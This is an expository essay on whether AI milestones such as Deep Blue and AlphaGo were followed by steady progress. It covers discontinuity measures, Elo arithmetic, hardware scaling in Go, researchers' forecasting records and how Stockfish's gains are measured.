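# Do milestone achievements by specialised AI systems lead to steady further gains?

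## What would it mean for an AI milestone to lead to further gains?

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. After each match many people inferred that stronger machines would soon follow and would be good at much more than a board game.

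Successes of this kind are milestones, meaning public results that cross a threshold people had set in advance. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, many saw the Kasparov match as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence. In *AlphaGo*, some weeks before the match in Seoul, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) called the program's methods general-purpose and hoped they might one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases.

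*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, offers a reason why people readily expect a milestone to lead to further gains. When a machine does something that would require a human to be very clever, they assume it will do well at other things too, because a clever human would. Human chess champions can also read a contract or cook dinner, but Deep Blue could not.

### Three claims in one

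The claim that an AI milestone will lead to further gains can mean at least three things. The first is same-task gain, where programs keep improving at the milestone task. The second is method transfer, where the technique behind the milestone succeeds at a different task, perhaps in a program that shares no code with the original. The third is growth in general capability, where a single system becomes good at many different tasks.

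Chess after Deep Blue shows that gains on the same task can continue without transfer to other tasks or more general capability. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a study of program ratings from 1984 to 2018, found fairly regular progress throughout, including the two decades after Kasparov's defeat. But Plaat recounts that the standard chess method, which looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by hand-written rules, produced amateur play at best when programmers tried it on Go. The top-rated chess engines could still only play chess.

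Transfer to Go is only one kind of transfer. The same techniques worked in checkers and often work in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A claim that a method transfers is therefore incomplete without a stated target. Go resembles chess in having two players, alternating turns and no hidden information. It was still a difficult target because nobody had found a quick rule for judging who stands better in a Go position.

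AlphaGo's makers assert all three claims about their own program. Ten years after the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credited AlphaGo with leading to AlphaGo Zero, a still stronger Go player; leading to AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements by related methods; and contributing to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. These attributions differ a good deal in strength. Anyone can check a Go result or inspect a shared algorithm. For Gemini, Hassabis writes that the latest versions use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, but does not say how much they add.

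### "Steady", and "followed by"

Steady gains are regular improvements over several years, rather than a jump followed by a plateau. Suppose two programs each gain 500 rating points in a decade, one by 50 points a year and the other entirely in its first year. Anyone forecasting year eleven should treat the two records very differently, despite the equal totals.

Progress in computer Go was uneven. In 2006 a new technique, Monte Carlo tree search, made programs much stronger by sampling possible continuations at random instead of trying to examine every move, as older programs did. By 2016, according to Plaat, programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years. When AlphaGo won, experts had still been expecting grandmaster-level play to take at least another ten years. Neither the gains of 2006 nor the later plateau would have been a reliable basis for predicting what came next.

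Not everyone who was impressed by AlphaGo expected steady progress. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, a post published during the match, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) treated AlphaGo as a rough illustration of sudden progress, in which an exciting result appears, the company adds research effort and computing power, and something much bigger happens five months later. He expected more powerful AI technology to make larger jumps. The same match was therefore used as evidence for both steady progress and progress in jumps, which is a reason to ask what pattern of progress a forecaster expects before asking whether the forecast came true.

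Dates can show that gains followed a milestone, but showing that the milestone caused them requires some idea of what would have happened without it, and nobody can rerun the history of AI without AlphaGo. A milestone and the later gains may also have a common cause. The historian Hansen Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, attributes the rise of modern machine learning to the combination, by 2012, of very large collections of data from the internet and graphics processors, which are chips designed for video games. AlphaGo and image recognition both benefited from that rise, and image recognition would very probably have gone on improving if no program had ever beaten Lee Sedol.

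A milestone can also lead to gains by attracting investment, even if its technique is not reused. Hsu relays the AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee's view that AlphaGo's victories were a "Sputnik moment" for East Asia, and reports that they spurred China to invest billions in the field. If so, AlphaGo helped to cause gains in systems that were not based on its design. Those gains would be a real effect of the milestone, but poor evidence that AlphaGo's method was general.

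### How the systems work

Developers build or train a specialised system for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Today it is usually a large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text. The boundary is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to related problems. Hassabis, whose company makes AlphaFold, calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized". If "general-purpose" is reserved for models as broad as a language model, AlphaFold 3 is specialised.

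Tree search is the oldest technique behind the game milestones. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained it with a small example. White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine positions. The program scores each position, with higher scores better for White, and assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. If the worst outcomes after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, White should play the first move, which guarantees at least +1. Looking further ahead adds more layers of branches, which is why the technique is called tree search.

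A chess program can't search every line of play to the end because there are too many. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one of these lines every millionth of a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate how good the position is. Shannon's sample formula counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement.

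A neural network can supply that estimate without a hand-written formula. It passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output across many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. These adjustments determine what the network detects. In an image network, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either.

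In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of a list of correct answers. The program acts, its environment returns a new situation and a reward, and the program shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In a game, the reward can be for winning. In self-play, the program's opponent is a version of itself, so only computing time limits the number of practice games, and the opponent improves along with the program. AlphaGo combined all of these techniques.

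### How to tell whether anything has improved

Outside games, researchers mostly track progress with benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a performance measure, which a research community adopts as a common basis for comparing methods. A rising score on one benchmark is evidence of same-task gain but only weak evidence of anything broader, since developers can tailor systems to the test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes research that narrowed to predicting particular benchmarks when it might have pursued more general abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even leading general-purpose models, which excel on difficult benchmarks, still fail at some basic tasks. A claim about general capability therefore needs results from many tests.

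Chess has something tidier. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, turns the gap between two players into a prediction. For a player with a lead of *d* rating points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With no rating lead, a player's expected score per game is 0.5. With a lead of 46 rating points, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−46/400)), or about 0.57. With a lead of 700, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)), or about 0.98. Over 100 games, a player with the 46-point lead should score about 57 points, and a player with the 700-point lead about 98.

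A modest lead is thus hard to see in a short match. With a 46-point advantage, the expected result over six games is roughly 3.4 to 2.6, close to Deep Blue's winning margin, and luck could easily reverse it. With a 700-point advantage, the stronger side can already expect nearly the maximum score, and at 1,400 points its expected score per game is 0.9997. Once programs are far ahead of people, further progress therefore barely changes the results of matches against people and can be seen only in games between programs.

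Under the formula, each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger side's expected score to the weaker side's by ten. A program that gained a modest 50 points every year would score about 98% against its original self after 14 years.

Elo ratings compare players within one pool, so a rating from a list of computer programs does not translate directly into a rating from a list of humans. Real games can also depart from the formula's predictions. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) reports that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not match the official predictions. The international chess federation compressed its rating scale in 2024 to bring predictions and results back into line.

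### Why the founders of AI chose games

Shannon conceded that a chess program was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he wanted one because he hoped that a solution would "act as a wedge" for similar problems of greater significance. He argued that chess suited this purpose for four reasons. The rules define the permitted moves and the goal exactly. The game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Its separate squares and moves suit digital computers. And people generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a good program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

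Shannon listed machines that might follow from work on chess, including ones that translate between languages, route telephone calls, design electrical circuits, orchestrate a melody and carry out logical deductions. He believed such devices were possible in the immediate future, but he listed them as separate machines. He was predicting that methods would transfer, and did not suggest that a chess player would itself become a translator. According to Hsu, the earliest AI pioneers thought that work on games would lead naturally to human-level intelligence, which is a far bolder claim about general capability.

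Researchers also kept using games for practical reasons. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists favour because it breeds quickly. Plaat adds that progress in a game is hard to dispute because one program either beats another or doesn't.

The same conveniences also give rise to the main objections. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that general intelligence had to come from contact with the physical world, which any game simplifies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected that reinforcement learning is too inefficient to reach human-level intelligence, since a computer can play games at enormous speed but a person cannot speed up time. Both objections concern transfer rather than same-task gain, and they suggest looking for transfer in tasks that, like games,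 have exact rules, fast repetition and undisputed outcomes. Formal mathematics, AlphaProof's subject, is one of these, because software can check a finished proof as conclusively as the rules of chess determine checkmate. Medical diagnosis lacks such a conclusive check after each attempt, and doctors cannot see patients at the speed a computer plays games.

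## Was the winning system a jump or a point on a trend?

To predict progress after a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how fast systems were improving before it. If the winning system was roughly where earlier progress pointed, the natural guess is that progress will continue at about the old rate. If it was far above the trend, the forecaster needs to find out what caused the jump and whether that can happen again. The win alone doesn't show which case applies, because even a program that improves by the same amount every year will eventually beat the human champion for the first time.

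### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out a way to measure the size of a jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose the record for some technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred.

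Because of the subtraction at the end, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day has only caught up and shows no discontinuity. Go programs had stalled for some years before AlphaGo, so by this measure part of AlphaGo's gain would also be catching up.

Estimating the earlier rate takes judgement. AI Impacts' researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they decide how far back it begins. They change the rate they expect after two surprising points in a row, but not after one. They call a jump robust only if it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point will often miss any line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

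The size of a jump can depend heavily on how it is measured. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was far bigger than any other ship of its time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the earlier record of Royal Navy ships. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* instead counts the years until a longer ship appeared and gets 41.

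AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found substantial jumps in 20 of them. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers looked for trends that they suspected contained jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally.

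### Chess and image recognition

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One was the error rate in ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest that a neural network called AlexNet famously won in 2012. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to extrapolate from.

The chess record is much longer. AI Impacts used a rating list from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware, and took the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years of progress beyond the trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes what seems to be the same jump as a bit over five years of progress. The two figures probably agree, since the four-year figure leaves out the year that had passed.

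Part of the 2008 jump came from the test equipment. Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and that the average program on its list gained 120 points. The best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the new computers account for more than two years of ordinary progress. The rest was probably real progress, because a new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time, and ratings also jumped on two other lists whose hardware had not changed.

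The Swedish list can't show whether Deep Blue stood above the trend, because it covers programs on standard computers and Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine. Grace reprints a longer chart that includes Deep Blue, using ratings Luke Muehlhauser compiled from several sources. Grace reads the whole chess record as showing smooth progress on the scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008. Ratings pooled from several sources are weaker evidence than a single list, but they give no sign that Deep Blue was a large outlier when it won in 1997.

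### The missing measurement for Go

AI Impacts' published case studies of jumps do not include Go, even though AlphaGo is the example people cite most. In a list of promising research projects that Sempere quotes, AI Impacts called Go "particularly important" to check, with playing strength adjusted for hardware. AI Impacts also said it had not investigated the claim that AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi as well as Go, was a discontinuity. It added that one large jump among many areas of AI would not make a jump in any other particular area much more likely.

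Grace (2020), in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. This estimate doesn't show whether progress was steady throughout or ended in a jump.

A rough estimate can be based on Grace's 2013 finding that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace attributed around half of the gain to better hardware. A stone is the unit of handicap in Go, where a weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, and is worth about one amateur grade. Progress was uneven. In a series of challenge matches against strong young players, the programs' record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point stayed the same for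 three years.

At the start of 2016, Facebook's Go program held a solid amateur 5-dan grade. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, treats a 9-dan professional, Lee Sedol's rank, as equal to an amateur 9-dan. On that scale, the gap between the program and Lee was four stones, or about four years of progress at the old rate, well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

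That number is probably too low. It is based on the assumption that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, but according to the site's own notes, grades from different countries and servers differ considerably. Beating Lee also shows only that AlphaGo was at least about as strong as he was. If the experts who expected to wait another ten years had read the trend correctly, the jump was equal to about ten years of progress. The jump could therefore plausibly have been anything from too small for AI Impacts to report to just large enough to qualify as substantial, and nobody has done a careful calculation.

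### Hardware, data and effort

The most detailed attempt to place AlphaGo on a trend is Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in March 2016, just before the Lee Sedol match. It examined AlphaGo's October 2015 win over Fan Hui, three times champion of Europe. AlphaGo won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Brundage argued that people should adjust for the hardware, data and human effort behind the result before treating it as progress in algorithms.

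AlphaGo's hardware varied widely between versions, and accounts of the match sometimes confuse the versions. CPUs are a computer's ordinary processors, and GPUs are its graphics processors.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rival programs | up to about 36 | none known |
| Facebook's program, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest tested version | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, single machine in DeepMind's main comparison with rivals | 48 | 8 |
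| AlphaGo, version that played the October 2015 match | 1,202 | 176 |
| AlphaGo, largest tested version | 1,920 | 280 |

The match figures come from computer-go.info and the others from Brundage, whose argument depends on the gap in strength between the smallest and largest versions. Extra hardware alone raised the Elo rating from about 2200 for the smallest version to well over 3000 for the largest, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. By the Elo formula, a lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%. Brundage judged that the smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than the leading rivals Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than Zen's newest experimental release.

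Going from 1 GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so AlphaGo gained very roughly 100 points per doubling. Grace had reported gains of about 100 points per doubling for much older Go programs, with smaller gains as the hardware grew. The comparison is loose, because AlphaGo's CPUs also multiplied by 40, but it suggests that AlphaGo improved with hardware at about the usual rate and had far more hardware.

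Hardware can't explain everything, however. Brundage points out that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even with its tree search switched off, which means that the neural networks were themselves an advance. According to computer-go.info, faster processors also did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until Monte Carlo tree search made extra computing power useful again.

How sudden a breakthrough looks depends partly on when someone decides to fund it. Brundage concluded that if a company had started the same project 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithms and the hardware of that day, the extra computing power might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman play in one jump. He also concluded that 10 or 20 years earlier, the same algorithms would probably not have reached superhuman play at all.

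The adjustment for data is less well supported. AlphaGo had learned partly from many games people had played on an online Go server, and Brundage wrote that nobody would know how much this mattered until DeepMind trained a version by self-play alone. DeepMind did so in 2017, and the new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. Strong play therefore did not depend on the human games, though they may have brought the first victory forward.

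A large group of experts with a large budget ought to make headway on a problem that mostly hobbyists and small teams had worked on. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program, and Grace's 2013 survey found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs. Several members of DeepMind's team also knew Go and computer Go very well, and they built some hand-written knowledge of the game into the search. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing program for learning Atari video games to Go and got the same result.

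### Rivals and forecasts before the match

Other developers also used AlphaGo's central technique. In late 2014, Go programmers began to consider the kind of neural networks used for images. Facebook's program used them and climbed two or three grades within a few months. In January 2016 the experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan on the same server, reportedly also because of neural networks. DeepMind's published comparison left out these recent programs. Brundage thought that including them would narrow AlphaGo's lead slightly but not close it.

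Some people had also expected the win. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage, writing just before the Seoul match, counted that as one year off. Grace later dated superhuman play to 2017, which would make the prediction two years off. About a year before the Fan Hui result became public, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Others, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade.

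Yamashita's success is encouraging for people who extrapolate trends, but it was a single forecast and partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage concedes that anyone who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. The original forecast was nearly right because a burst of progress made up for the slowdown.

Brundage also forecast the result of the Lee match. DeepMind had tested its versions of AlphaGo at two seconds a move, and the match would allow closer to five minutes. Brundage extended the relation between GPUs and ratings to cover the extra thinking time and got a rating of around 3500, about Lee's level, before any improvement to the algorithms. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance, and it won. But DeepMind had also been improving the algorithms, so the victory doesn't show that more computation alone would have been enough.

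### The case for a jump

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the victory over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". That is hard to dispute if playing strength is left unadjusted. No program had beaten a professional of Fan's standing in an even match, and the strongest public rivals were still at amateur grades.

Yudkowsky accepts much of Brundage's description but draws the opposite lesson. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he grants that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, yet says it still broke the trend in Go. He argues that one could list many gradual technical precursors, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. The familiar ingredients make Brundage less impressed by the win as progress in algorithms, while they worry Yudkowsky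 because a small addition to known techniques can evidently produce a large change in what a system can do.

The wiki page also raises the question of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind. The public saw a program appear at professional level, but the company's researchers may have watched it improve week by week. A trend drawn from published results will show a jump wherever a well-funded group works in private, even if the group's progress was gradual.

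Which description to use depends on the forecast. The unadjusted jump is the better guide to whether a machine might suddenly become champion in another field, since a rich laboratory could take up another neglected problem at any time. For predicting how fast Go programs would improve after 2016, the adjusted figure is more useful because it separates gains that could continue from those that came from DeepMind's sudden increase in spending.

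### How well researchers date milestones

If milestones mostly fell on trend, researchers in the field should be able to predict when they will happen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using two surveys of machine learning researchers, one from 2016 and their own from 2019. Respondents gave probabilities that AI would reach particular milestones by particular dates. These probabilities imply an expected number of successes. For example, if ten milestones each have a 20% chance, the expected number is two.

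The 2016 group expected 3.92 of their milestones to be reached by January 1, 2022, and two were. The 2019 group expected 1.65, and one was. Both groups seem to have been a little too optimistic, but the numbers are too small to prove it, as both results lie within the 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 7 for the earlier survey and 0 to 4 for the later one. The comparison also makes the 2016 group look more optimistic than it was, because its survey asked when a leading laboratory could reach each milestone within a year if it chose to, whereas the count includes only milestones that somebody reached and announced.

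Researchers did worse on individual dates. The 2016 group gave even odds that AI would beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker by the middle of 2021, and a program called Pluribus did it in 2019. They gave even odds for a set of Atari games by late 2033, but DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020, more than 13 years sooner. Even the 2019 group, who answered five or six months before that result, put the even-odds date at 2024. Forecasts for the video game Angry Birds were too early. Both groups expected AI to beat the best human players at it before reaching any other milestone. The 2016 group gave even odds of this by the middle of 2020, but it had not happened by January 2022.

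Poker and Atari do not show that researchers are generally too cautious. When a count stops early, the milestones already reached will include many that arrived ahead of schedule, because the late ones have not yet been reached. This count also stopped almost eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several of the remaining milestones concerned writing and mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues thought a number of them might already be feasible.

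Zhang and colleagues planned to score the forecasts again as more milestones fell, but the field still had little scoring of this kind four years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list a lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. They also report that in one large survey of researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. Because the two medians are so far apart, at least one must be wrong by more than six years.

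### Why the pace may not last

A win that depends on an unusual burst of resources can be followed by much slower gains. If each doubling of hardware adds roughly 100 rating points, a laboratory that increases its hardware 280-fold for one project, or about eight doublings, will improve its program by about 800 points, perhaps within a year or two. To gain another 800 points in the same way, the laboratory would have to multiply its hardware by 280 again, from 280 GPUs to 78,400. If it instead keeps its budget level and waits for better chips, which have tended to double in power about every two years, the program will gain about 50 points a year and need 16 years to gain 800. It would take even longer if each doubling added fewer points than the last.

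Staff and data work in a similar way. A project can grow from two people to 20 in a year, but it is unlikely to grow from 20 to 200 in the next, and a program can benefit from an existing archive of human games only once. With each of these steps, progress that would have come in later years arrives early. A line through the last point before the burst and the first point after it has a slope that nobody can keep up without spending ever more.

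The *Great Eastern* is an extreme example of a jump. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to be far longer than other ships of its day, and no one built a longer one until 1899.

But some jumps do begin a period of faster progress. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which any known substance conducts electricity without resistance, by an amount equal to 140 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found that the record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before then and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, as researchers explored related compounds. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identified 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, and the project had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

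Brunel's ship was harder for others to improve on than the ceramic. It was very large and expensive, and a competitor had to build a larger one to beat it. The ceramic opened up a family of materials that any suitably equipped laboratory could investigate. AlphaGo resembled the ship in that few groups could match its cluster of 176 GPUs in 2016. But as with the ceramic, others could still make progress, because neural networks were already making Go programs stronger on far smaller machines.

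## Do programs keep improving at a task after they beat the best humans?

Chess programs have kept improving for the 29 years since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so the improvement came from other programs and other teams. In 2020, the leading program changed how it evaluates positions. Testers have measured chess programs unusually carefully, so the record shows how a measure of progress can stop being useful while programs are still improving.

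### From a match win to a clear lead

Deep Blue's victory did not settle whether machines were stronger than people at chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs overtook the best humans in 2006, when Rybka 1.2, a commercial program for ordinary PCs, reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list. The highest human rating until then was Kasparov's peak of 2851. The comparison is rough because human and computer ratings come from separate pools, but it has some basis because the Swedish association had calibrated its list in 2000 with games against people.

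The main matches from the intervening years, which Regan lists in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, fit the later date. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with programs in 2003. It was not until 2005 that a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, a leading grandmaster, 5.5–0.5. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 a year later.

Regan also used Rybka 3 to judge the quality of each move and converted the results into ratings. Deep Blue's moves in 1997 rated 2850 and Kasparov's 2585, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points. The two ranges overlap, so even this analysis can't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

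The pace of improvement in chess programs did not visibly change after they overtook the best humans. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, close to the 50 a year that Grace had found for earlier programs. Some of this gain came from faster test computers, but much of it came from better software. Regan describes a 2014 experiment in which a new engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

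### How rival methods ended up in one program

One man, Vasik Rajlich, designed Rybka. Stockfish, which first appeared in 2008 and now leads the field, is free and open-source, so anyone can propose a change to it. Volunteers lend computers to a testing system called Fishtest, which plays the changed program against the existing one. Stockfish's developers say it typically takes tens of thousands of games to measure a difference accurately at this level. According to *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, making the program run 1% faster adds only about two rating points in short games and one and a half in longer ones. A program that improves through many such small changes is likely to improve fairly smoothly.

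In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by self-play, seriously challenged the pattern of smooth progress. The encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)* records that it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or about two years of progress at the usual rate. In a further 1,200 games from set openings, AlphaZero scored 61%, a lead of about 78 points.

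Stockfish improved by a similar amount without a neural network. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests successive releases on one type of ordinary processor, rates version 11, from January 2020, between 104 and 131 points above version 8, the release AlphaZero had beaten, depending on how much time the programs get. The older approach could clearly still improve a lot, though this doesn't prove that version 11 would have matched AlphaZero, because the opponents and conditions were different.

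Meanwhile, volunteers had rebuilt AlphaZero's method as an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. Gary Linscott, who also worked on Stockfish, led the effort. Leela appeared in January 2018 and about a year later lost the final of the main engine championship to Stockfish, 50.5 to 49.5.

An invention from shogi finally brought neural networks into Stockfish. In 2018 Yu Nasu devised a network that an ordinary processor can evaluate in less than a millionth of a second, whereas Leela's much larger network needs a graphics processor to run well. Nasu's network is fast because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the sums from the previous position instead of starting again. When Stockfish's developers turned this shortcut off, the program examined 46% fewer positions a second and lost about 68 rating points.

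In September 2020, Stockfish 12 adopted a network of this kind to replace the hand-written scoring that chess programs had used since Shannon. The index shows a gain of 90 to 168 points, depending on the time limit, over version 11, which was less than eight months old. In games of about a minute a side, the gain was 105 points, compared with about 32 a year over the previous three years. AI Impacts' formula then gives a jump of 105/32 − 0.6, or about 2.6 years. The other two time limits give 1.6 and 3.7 years. All three results are well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

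The lines of programs descended from Deep Blue and AlphaZero then combined in Stockfish. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that the team behind its rival Leela supplied billions of positions to train the network in Stockfish 14, and that version 16 dropped hand-written evaluation altogether. For version 19, Stockfish's developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. Stockfish still searches in the old way, with elaborate shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves, but much of its judgement of positions now comes from Leela, which was built on AlphaZero's method.

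### What "up to 46 points" means

The project's announcements suggest that progress has hardly slowed. Testers play each opening twice, with the programs swapping colours, and a program wins the pair of games if it scores more than one point in total. In the table below, the reported Elo gains and the ratios of pairs won to pairs lost come from Stockfish's developers, who compare each version with the previous whole-numbered one. The final column shows how far the same versions moved in the independent index across its three time limits.

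| Version | Released | Reported Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost | Gain in Computer Chess Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 | 2 to 54 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 7 to 17 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 4 | 10 to 31 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 | list predates it |

Version 19 came seven months after version 18, while the earlier gaps were 14 to 17 months, so at face value the pace has picked up. But the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost fell from as much as 12 to a little over 3, so the four versions may not have improved equally even though their Elo gains were similar.

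"Up to" means the figure comes from the most favourable of the conditions tested. The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Stockfish's developers state in the version 16 announcement that the gain is from self-play, and the later figures also come from matches against an earlier Stockfish. Two versions of one program share most of their code and play in similar ways. If the new version looks slightly further ahead in the same kinds of position, it can exploit the same errors again and again. A program that plays differently makes different errors, so the improvement may matter less against it. Fishtest adds to this effect because it selects changes that succeed against Stockfish itself.

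Pohl's *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* measures Stockfish's progress against a mix of other engines. In January 2026, a development version three weeks older than version 18 played 1,000 games against each of 15 leading engines and finished 22 points above version 17.1. The index puts version 17.1 between 2 and 10 points above version 17, so the gain since version 17 was probably between 24 and 32 points, compared with the advertised 46. For version 16, however, the index shows a gain of 54 points at the shortest time limit, which is more than advertised.

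In the 1980s, chess designers forecast the strength of future machines by making a program play copies of itself that searched less deeply. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each extra half-move of search added about 200 rating points, but a follow-up experiment found smaller gains at greater depths. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had run extensive self-play experiments of their own, warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. The team behind Deep Blue's predecessor still projected that much deeper search would bring a rating of 3400, but Deep Blue's moves in 1997 rated 2850 by Regan's measure.

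Draws distort the figures in the opposite direction. Top engines now draw almost all their games against one another from balanced openings. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The 21 decisive games alone would imply a lead of about 390 points for the winner. With the draws included, the winner's score is 58.5%, which implies a lead of only 60 points.

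Testers get more decisive games by starting from openings that give one side a clear advantage. A stronger program can then win with the better side and hold a draw with the worse one. In Pohl's tournament of 120,000 games, White won 49.7%, Black won 0.8%, and the rest were drawn. Using these openings widens the rating gaps between programs again, but it tests them in positions that careful players would avoid. Scoring the games in pairs widens the gaps further. When Pohl rescored the same games this way, the development version's lead over 17.1 rose from 22 points to 68.

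The measured lead of one program over another depends heavily on the openings used. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 with a minute per side plus a little extra for each move, version 17 led by 164 Elo points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones. Even from balanced openings, version 14 won only 131 of 35,840 pairs of games, while version 17 won 13,475 and the other 22,234 were drawn.

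Comparing thinking time avoids some of these difficulties. In games of about ten seconds a side, version 14 needed roughly six times as long as version 17 to play equally well. With a minute a side, it needed about 16 times as long. Version 17's Elo lead in balanced games still shrank from 108 points to 72 in the longer games, because longer games bring more draws.

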